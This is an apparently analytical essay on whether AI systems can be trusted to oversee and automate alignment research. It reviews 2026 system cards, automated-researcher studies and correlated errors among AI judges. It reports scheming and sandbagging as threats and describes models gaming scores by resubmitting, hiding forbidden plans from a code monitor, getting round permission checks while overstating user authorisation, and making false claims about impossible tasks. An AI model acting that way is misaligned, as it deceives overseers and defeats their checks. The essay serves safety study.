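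A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a *fuzzy* task doesn't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are those that humans systematically misjudge.

Deciding what an experiment implies about an AI's alignment takes judgement. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and count how often it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and then judge how much the result matters. Choosing which lines of research to pursue takes similar judgement.

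Scientists have made lasting mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. They were able to correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only after releasing a misaligned AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that the most direct feedback on an AI is often the least safe to collect.

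People also make errors on fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find, mainly because of how it learns. Developers train it to produce research that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the judges miss. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive them.

An AI may also make different mistakes from a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. AIs can produce far more research than people have time to review carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on concepts that people can't understand. If an AI invents a faulty measure of alignment, all later work that tries to improve on that measure will inherit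 the fault.

### Ten reassuring papers that count as one

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it reports its measurements correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why AIs behave as they do, so if that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people initially think Agent 1 is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a test that a non-scheming AI always passes and a scheming AI passes half the time, and Agent 1 passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that Agent 1 is scheming is then 1/1,025, about 0.1%.

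Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming AI passes every test. The probability that a scheming AI passes all ten tests becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101. The probability that Agent 1 is scheming is then 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, more than ninety times the earlier figure. Another ninety tests based on the same theory would leave that probability at about 9%.

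Papers can also be wrong together for reasons other than a shared theory. Copies of one AI have the same training and the same blind spots, which is also a problem when several AIs check one another. Human reviewers share biases too. Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are not. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

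People could ask an AI to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to worry about, but they would then be trusting the AI's judgement about which papers matter.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this would happen, and they concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. That is only mildly reassuring, because people can't work out how many errors they have missed from the ones they have caught. The argument also applies to the base AI, because the people assessing it can misread an experiment or count the same evidence twice, just as an AI can.

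### Proposed remedies and replies

Asking people for more feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because the errors get through when people approve them. Bowkis and colleagues see two other ways to train AIs for this work.

One approach is to train an AI on a similar task that people can mark, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers who want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI learns to predict a bad measure. People also can't check whether the skill has carried over unless they can already judge the harder task. Otherwise, they would need a good theory of when skills carry over, which they don't yet have.

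The alternative is *scalable oversight*, which uses methods such as iterated amplification and debate between AIs to split hard questions into parts. Some parts will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a different AI. Splitting helps only if those parts are easier than the original question. People then have to combine the answers, and no existing method does this satisfactorily when the uncertainties are connected.

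Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that could help. Developers could give an AI the notes from a research project that finished after the AI's training data ends, and compare how it continues the project with what the researchers did. They could take tasks that only experts can judge, and see which methods bring non-experts' judgements closer to the experts'. They could also have one team prompt an AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. The first experiment looks especially useful for choosing a base AI, because it tests judgement on problems whose outcomes people already know.

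Published responses have been limited. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked how its model of research allows for lucky discoveries and ideas from outside the field, and why it doesn't draw on theories of science. These gaps are reasonable to point out, but filling them wouldn't make connected evidence easier to combine.

Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. His optimism is most plausible for a base AI. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that researchers can reliably test alignment methods on AIs weaker than people, where mistakes do less harm. But good evidence about a weak AI doesn't show whether it can judge a stronger one.

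### What developers reported in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded the company's rating of the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as "very low". By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos 5.1 as "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity evaluations. With hindsight, the July rating was too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of a "very low" rating for an earlier model, but accepts that nothing in it shows that model to be unsafe.

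Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the "low" rating, and the model achieved the best scores so far on the behavioural audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had extended its testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but admits that the testing still has limits.

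Outside testing did little to fill the gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release. It studied how much the model could speed up AI research but didn't try to assess its alignment.

A "low" rating also doesn't mean that a model is fit to be an overseer. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues partly that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and partly that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment. A model could pose little risk for these reasons without being trustworthy. If people stopped checking a base AI's work, they would lose some of the protection on which the rating depends.

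In the report, Anthropic also has to combine evidence in the way that worries Bowkis and colleagues. It concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" for four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of the training it actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four reasons together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. A kind of hidden goal that Anthropic's methods can't detect would weaken the evidence from both earlier models and the tests of the new one.

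OpenAI's evidence on Astra is harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI considers it better aligned overall. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. To the extent that the flags depend on reading its reasoning, the lower count could reflect less misbehaviour or more misbehaviour that went unnoticed. Astra also did better in tests of its actions, which avoid this problem but share the other weaknesses of behavioural tests.

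Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. However, the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

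### Verdicts on current models

Evidence can count against an AI much more decisively than in its favour, because one serious lapse may be enough to disqualify it from a particular job, while a long run of good behaviour can't rule out scheming.

Several models fall short of the more demanding standards. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is still "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers, so the model doesn't yet meet Clymer's capability condition for replacing them. Mythos 5.2 has sped up research at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, where the model overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. An overseer with this fault could mistake a familiar method for a real advance in safety.

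Other models have failed on honesty or on following rules. GPT-5.5 made false claims about impossible tasks, so it is a poor choice for any job where people would have to take its reports on trust. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In rare cases it also got round broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That makes scheming a less likely explanation, but an overseer that exaggerates its authority is still unsafe.

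**Shown trustworthy.** No current model has been shown trustworthy enough to oversee other AIs unchecked. The best results, such as Opus 5.5's audit scores and Astra's smaller number of flags, are mostly comparisons with earlier models, and a model can beat its predecessor without being good enough. The honest unit from the previous section is the most realistic candidate because it answers narrow questions, many of which people could check. Developers could measure how often it was wrong, but would still have to show that the larger scheme was safe.

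Nobody can yet say with confidence, using present tests, whether the leading models would stay honest where no one could check them. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, but it might also have found none if the model was scheming well. Better tests could narrow this uncertainty. For instance, if Mythos 5.2 behaved equally well after researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested, its low rate of sandbox escapes would be much stronger evidence in its favour.

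## Choosing what to do when no AI passes

If no candidate meets the standard for a base AI, developers have several options. They can stop making AIs more capable and leave people as the only overseers for now. They can start the chain with a weaker AI, or with one that answers questions but never acts. They can give an untrusted AI only work that people can check, or trust it with some tasks and not others. They can also use the most trustworthy AI they have, even though it doesn't meet the standard. Developers can combine most of these options, and people who argue for one usually want some of the others too.

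### Waiting

Waiting helps only if developers stop building stronger AIs in the meantime. A developer that keeps building them with only people as overseers will soon have an AI that people can't judge, which is the problem a chain of AI overseers is meant to solve.

A real pause gives researchers time to improve their tests, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an AI. Its main drawback is that rivals may not pause. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also points out that trustworthy AIs might save people from dying of disease or old age, so more people could die during a long delay. In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, Michael Dickens (2025) still wants AI companies to support a global halt on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe.

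Joe Carlsmith thinks leaving all the research to people would be a poor use of the time. Building an AI that does safety research as well as the top human experts should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the AI researcher and get its help. This seems right, but people would also have to know they had succeeded, and a developer that built a trustworthy AI researcher might be unable to tell it from its failed attempts.

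Carlsmith accepts that people may not be clever enough to build either. They could then refrain from ever building superintelligence, or look for ways to enhance human researchers, such as whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. An emulated person might have human values from the start, but Carlsmith worries that developers would have to hold back from building superintelligence for too long while others worked on emulation.

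The best time to pause depends on how long the pause can last. Greenblatt suggests that a developer with little time to spare should use most of it late, when its AIs are as capable as it can make them while keeping them somewhat safe. He expects extra time to be easier to get by then, though he isn't sure. If the developer had decades to spare, it would make sense to slow down much earlier, or even to stop immediately.

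### Starting with a weaker AI

Redwood Research favours starting with AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research. Greenblatt thinks they probably shouldn't be cleverer than top human experts, because cleverer AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. A weaker scheming AI would also be less able to take over, though he has little hope of recovering after starting with a scheming AI.

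A weaker AI may work more slowly, but Greenblatt mostly dismisses this concern. He compares an AI that works 20 times as fast as people with one that works 500 times as fast. The slower AI can do research that would take people a year in about 18 days, and the faster one in less than a day. That difference is small if people need three months to prepare for the hand-over. It would matter more for a job that takes people twenty years, which would take the slower AI a year and the faster one about two weeks. Greenblatt answers that the weaker AIs could themselves decide to bring in stronger ones.

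A weak AI may also be unable to do the overseer's job. Developers can reduce this problem by training it in the skills the job needs. Greenblatt suggests training on forecasting, or on games in which the player has to act while very uncertain about the world, because both need good judgement and are easy to score.

There may be no AI that is both capable enough to start the chain and weak enough to be a cautious choice. Safety research offers few examples to learn from, so a base AI might have to learn as efficiently as a top expert. But an AI that could do that could also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become far more capable than any expert. Greenblatt tentatively thinks AIs could get by with less efficient learning, because they can make up for it with more data and their other advantages.

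Despite these problems, developers are better off with an honest AI that isn't good enough at the job than with a brilliant one that may be scheming, because they can measure competence more easily than honesty and know more about how to improve it.

### Starting with an AI that doesn't act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions, but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would come up with theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

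Bengio wants to use such an AI for research and as a guardrail for other AIs. If another AI proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely it was to cause harm, and the system would block the action if that likelihood was too high.

An AI with no goals has no reason to scheme, so this design would remove the fault that is hardest to test for. However, people would still have to check that training had produced an AI without goals, using the same kinds of evidence that were inconclusive for other AIs. The guardrail would work best when harm soon follows an action. But a new AI might cause harm only years after its release, for reasons that depend on thousands of design choices, and even an honest estimate of that risk could be badly wrong.

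Starting with an AI that only answers questions also has practical drawbacks. The leading models are built to act, so a developer whose candidates had all failed would have to build a different kind of AI first. Meanwhile, rivals could keep selling AIs that do the work themselves.

### Giving an untrusted AI only work that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith divides research by how people can judge it. The easiest kind to judge only requires checking whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In normal science, people check whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to think the question through, and they often still disagree, as philosophers do.

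Carlsmith would first automate the research that experiments or proofs can check, then use it to help automate conceptual research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk he gave at Anthropic in April 2025, he calls this a "one-two punch". For example, automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on whether an AI that behaves well on easy tasks also behaves well on hard ones. They could also collect evidence that AIs are dangerous, which might persuade people to slow down.

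With this approach, a developer can get useful work from an AI before knowing whether it deserves trust. A scheming AI could still sandbag, and people checking its result couldn't see the better one it withheld. It might also use its access to the developer's computers for other purposes. Carlsmith finds getting expert-level research out of scheming AIs "quite scary", and thinks it would probably require very good ways of checking their work.

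A critic of the essay replied that even normal science depends on thinking that is hard to check. If an AI reviewing a paper reports that the experiment measured the wrong thing, people can look into that, but they can't confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, people will face the same difficulty in automating other sciences, where there is plenty of money to be made by solving it. This may be true of research in general, but it is less comforting for a chain, because an overseer that approves its successor is reporting that nothing is missing.

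Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much a reliable score matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten known faults, including deception, flattery and making things up, out of small, openly available models. For each fault, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and posted the result for the others to read. The researchers barred the copies from using the test questions or imitating a stronger model's behaviour.

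For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a model from 60% to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an AI couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid another safety test from the AIs.

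The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. But hiding a test wasn't enough by itself. When the AIs worked to improve their results on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. People proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the AIs found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AIs, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results and the AIs' best score was the highest of roughly 150. But the AIs cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by AIs.

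A monitor found cheating in 39 of the AIs' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other attempts, AIs copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed the code. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined AI might tamper with the scoring.

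They also tried something close to a link in a chain by having Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Opus 4.8, write training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than some published training methods use.

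That is a striking result for so little data, but the conditions were favourable. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the capability gap was tiny. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the same audit score that the researchers used to judge it. People had chosen the ten faults, so Sonnet 5 had no score to improve for any fault they hadn't thought of.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on research tasks that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Opus had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the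 original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Opus had done the engineering well. It read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Its first hypotheses were sensible and similar to the authors' own, but it dropped them after small, badly designed tests. In the study of personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished both projects with more than half of its credit unspent.

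Opus also made poor use of criticism. A separate copy of Opus reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, though it listed them among trivial ones. Opus needed to rethink the project, but it only added caveats and narrowed its claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the reviewing copy was, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones too.

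They found no significant cheating. Opus began with exciting claims and dropped them when its experiments contradicted them. It seems to have been honest but to have had poor judgement, the combination that Bowkis and colleagues fear in an AI that writes safety assessments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may be out of date.

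For now, the two studies support Carlsmith's advice to begin with work that people can check. They give much less support to the second half of his plan, because Opus 4.8 did well when people had decided what to measure and badly when it had to decide for itself. A developer could reasonably use an untrusted AI to fix known faults today, while people still decide which faults to look for.

### Trusting an AI with some tasks only

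Developers can also stop checking an AI on some tasks while continuing to check it on others. Greenblatt expects this to be important well before anyone defers to AIs completely. Developers might even divide up a single task, for example by accepting an AI's research conclusions without checking them while still preventing it from copying itself to another computer.

This saves people's time for the work where mistakes would be worst and gives them a way to learn more about the AI. If the AI's likely failures would be easy to notice and do little harm, Redwood Research suggests letting AIs and people work in parallel, then deciding whether the AIs' contribution was worth having.

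Tasks affect one another, so an AI can influence decisions it isn't trusted to make. For example, a developer might trust an AI only to summarise test results, but people might then use the summary to decide whether to release the next model. If the AI left out one bad result, it could determine their decision. Greenblatt is similarly unsure whether people could rely on much less trustworthy AIs if they kept the highest-level strategic decisions for themselves, because those AIs would still be advising them.

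### Using the most trustworthy AI available

Even when every AI in a group does badly, one of them will be the most trustworthy. A developer in a hurry may be tempted to treat that AI as qualified just because it did better than the others.

An example with invented numbers shows why it isn't one. Suppose 20% of candidates are trustworthy, and a test passes 90% of the trustworthy ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

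| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not trustworthy | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

A candidate that passes is trustworthy with probability 180/340, or only about 53%. One that fails is trustworthy with probability 20/660, or about 3%. If every candidate fails, even the best one may have only about a 3% chance of being trustworthy. The chance might be somewhat higher for a candidate that barely failed, but only if the test reliably separates near misses from bad failures.

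If many candidates fail, the developer should also question the 20% estimate. On the original numbers, ten independent candidates would all fail only 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). If that happened, the developer should suspect either that trustworthy AIs are rarer than it thought, which would put the best candidate's chance of being trustworthy below 3%, or that the test is too harsh. On the original numbers, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the ten was trustworthy, but nobody would know which.

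Choosing the top scorer makes matters worse, because it favours AIs that merely look trustworthy. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates. Twenty are trustworthy and score between 80 and 95 out of 100, because they make some mistakes and admit them. Seventy-five are careless and score below 70. The other five are schemers that score 98 because they know exactly what the testers want. Picking at random from the candidates that score at least 80 gives the developer a trustworthy AI 80% of the time, while picking the top scorer always gives it a schemer.

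Luck has a similar effect even when none of the candidates is scheming. The more candidates a developer compares, the more likely the winner is to have been lucky. Chen and colleagues expect their own AIs' best scores to be too high because each was the maximum of many noisy results. To address this, they used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, then judged the chosen method with a separate audit that had played no part in the choice. Developers could do the same with candidates for a base AI, as long as they didn't choose again whenever the final audit disappointed them.

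Testing the same AI repeatedly can also let an untrustworthy one pass. Suppose an untrustworthy AI passes by luck on 20% of attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, it will pass at least once 89% of the time, and a trustworthy AI will almost certainly do so. A pass would then raise the probability that a candidate is trustworthy only from 20% to about 22%. Most of the cheating AIs in the study by Chen and colleagues cheated this way. A developer could do the same accidentally by making a small change to a model after each failure and retesting it.

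Developers could find a better candidate by pooling their AIs. One proposal is that the leading companies agree in advance to jointly deploy the most aligned AI, whoever built it. The company that works hardest on safety won't always have the most aligned AI, since success also depends on luck. Suppose Firm A's AI has a 10% chance of being trustworthy and Firm B's has a 4% chance. Firm A gives its AI the test from the table, which it has a 73% chance of failing. If it fails, its chance of being trustworthy drops to about 1.4%, and Firm A should prefer Firm B's AI to its own.

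An agreement like this would weaken a company's motive for rushing out a bad AI before its rivals. The companies would have to show one another their test results and agree on what counts as aligned, and the losers would have to accept the outcome even with a great deal of money at stake. They would also need a minimum standard, because otherwise the agreement would favor the best AI available even if it was probably untrustworthy. In the example, Firm A's AI is the better of the two but has a 96% chance of being untrustworthy, so the companies should promise to deploy neither in that case.

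How trustworthy the best candidate has to be depends on the job. Even an AI with a 3% chance of being trustworthy can look for bugs if it runs in a secure system and people check each bug it reports. Using it as the first link in a chain of overseers would be reckless unless every other option was worse.

### Going ahead because time is short

In a post for Redwood Research published on 12 February 2026, Greenblatt thinks that if a developer has to hurry and can't get more time for safety work, its best available choice is likely to be full deference to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability. He doesn't try to prove this, and he also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be far better.

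Greenblatt would defer to AIs only after what he calls the *indifference point*, when his best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives. This point comes earlier as the alternatives get worse. If time is running out and the next developer is likely to be more careless, deferring could become the better choice while it is still extremely dangerous. He thinks that with little enough time, it could even make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming, as a last resort.

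The developer also has to decide how to divide the time it has before a rival catches up. Each month that people spend improving the base AI leaves the base AI one month less to work on its successors. If the AIs would work very quickly after the hand-over, Greenblatt would spend most of the time improving the base AI first.

Dickens thinks that relying on AIs to solve alignment is a bad plan whatever the details. AI companies don't know how hard the problem is, though they doubt they can solve it themselves. They plan to use a method that nobody has used before, and failure could kill everyone. Dickens argues that people in this position should expect the problem to be harder, and the method to work less well, than they think. He compares the companies to a space agency that wants to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and that is reassured by its progress from maple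 rockets to oak ones.

This is a good reason to distrust confident plans, but it doesn't show which option is safest. A worldwide halt to such a profitable technology would also be new, and nobody knows how hard it would be to enforce.

Dickens recognises that a company might go ahead because it expects a more careless rival to build superintelligence otherwise. He thinks this reasoning is mistaken, but he respects it more than the companies' published plans, which don't admit that they are dangerously bad or that a coordinated slowdown would be much better. He thinks this silence helps create the race. Other people take the danger less seriously because the companies seem unworried, so nobody organises a slowdown and the companies feel forced to continue.

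Greenblatt's post comes close to the admission that Dickens wanted, though he works at Redwood Research, which isn't one of the companies building these AIs. *Bootstrapped Alignment* makes a similarly reluctant case for accepting a weakly aligned AI, partly because people probably won't stop building AI unless industrial civilisation collapses.

Most of this disagreement is about whether anyone can obtain a delay. Suppose that deferring now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. A successful delay would reduce the risk to 10%, but a failed attempt would let a careless rival go first, with a risk of 50%. If *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, the risk of trying for a delay is:

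0.1*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)

This is less than 30% whenever *p* is more than one half. Greenblatt is writing about a developer for which *p* is close to zero. Dickens believes companies can raise *p* by telling the truth about their plans, and lower it when they act as if those plans were acceptable.

Greenblatt acknowledges that companies are biased judges of *p*. He imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk that AIs take over, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Such leaders would have a motive to believe that delay was impossible. They might also ignore a base AI that advised them to slow down, and so lose part of the benefit of having a trustworthy one. He also worries that companies will keep training stronger AIs but put off preparing to hand work over to AIs, because the hand-over sounds more frightening.

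Greenblatt's argument is therefore sound for a developer that can't get more time, but a developer's own word isn't enough to establish that it can't. Before a developer starts a chain with an AI that has failed its tests, it should at least publish its estimate of the risk and say how it tried to get more time. Outsiders could then challenge the claim that time had run out, and some might be persuaded to help provide more.

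## Using several AIs when none is trusted alone

A developer with no trustworthy AI may still have several mediocre ones. If each catches most of the faults in a successor, and they miss different ones, the group might do the job of a single trustworthy base AI. The group helps only if its members' failures are largely independent, just as a second medical opinion helps little if both doctors learned from the same faulty textbook.

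### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five overseers vote on whether a successor is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Each overseer is wrong one time in five, but the majority is wrong only about one time in seventeen.

Now suppose that 10% of cases fool all five at once. Each overseer must then be right in 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, of the other cases to be right 80% of the time overall. The majority is right in 98.8% of those other cases, which is 0.9 × 0.988, or about 89%, of all cases. Adding overseers can only improve the 98.8%, so a group of any size is right at most 90% of the time.

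| Number of overseers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 10% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | just under 90% |

The difference is much larger when the vote is unanimous. When five overseers all agree, they are wrong about one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but about one time in six if 10% of cases fool everyone. In the second situation, a split vote is more reliable than a unanimous one, with the majority right 97% of the time, because a split rules out the cases that fool everyone.

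A developer could instead let any single overseer veto a successor. This would catch nearly all the scattered errors, but five independent overseers would, between them, also reject about two thirds of the safe successors. It would not catch the cases that fool every overseer, because none of them would use the veto.

### How often AIs make the same mistakes

Two accurate AIs agree most of the time simply because both are right. If two independent models are each 90% accurate, they will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA, which has this general form:

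(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. When nine models judged other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. In a chain, a successor may closely resemble its overseers, so they may rate it too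 highly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. The 33% baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even students who have never met often choose the same one.

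Later studies estimate how much these shared errors weaken a vote. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In the example where 10% of cases fool everyone, ρ is 0.44, so the five overseers are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more overseers can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.25 here.

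Real models are about this bad. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges of equal accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 0.02% for independent judges. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when the models disagreed.

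All the models tend to get hard questions wrong, but across three sets of problems this explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of weighting their votes barely helped.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. The errors of five smaller models had a correlation of 0.20, but their majority was right 70.5% of the time, so a developer would still be better off with the three strong models.

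Copies of one model do no better. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies forecasting together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and were slightly less accurate than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures should be discounted somewhat, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

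A developer who looks only at the average correlation between judges can also think a group is improving when its verdicts are getting less reliable. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that a subgroup of judges with a known bias was often wrong together. The group's verdicts became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the group appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4.

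### Whether alignment methods fail together

Overseers can also fail together because the methods meant to align them share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

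To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai took seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail, and argued through all 49 combinations. Besides approaches already described, the methods include training on feedback from people or from AIs, debate between AIs before a human judge, and *representation engineering*, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. One of the conditions is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

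| Condition | Methods that it might defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the method's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Scheming appears early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
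| Emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
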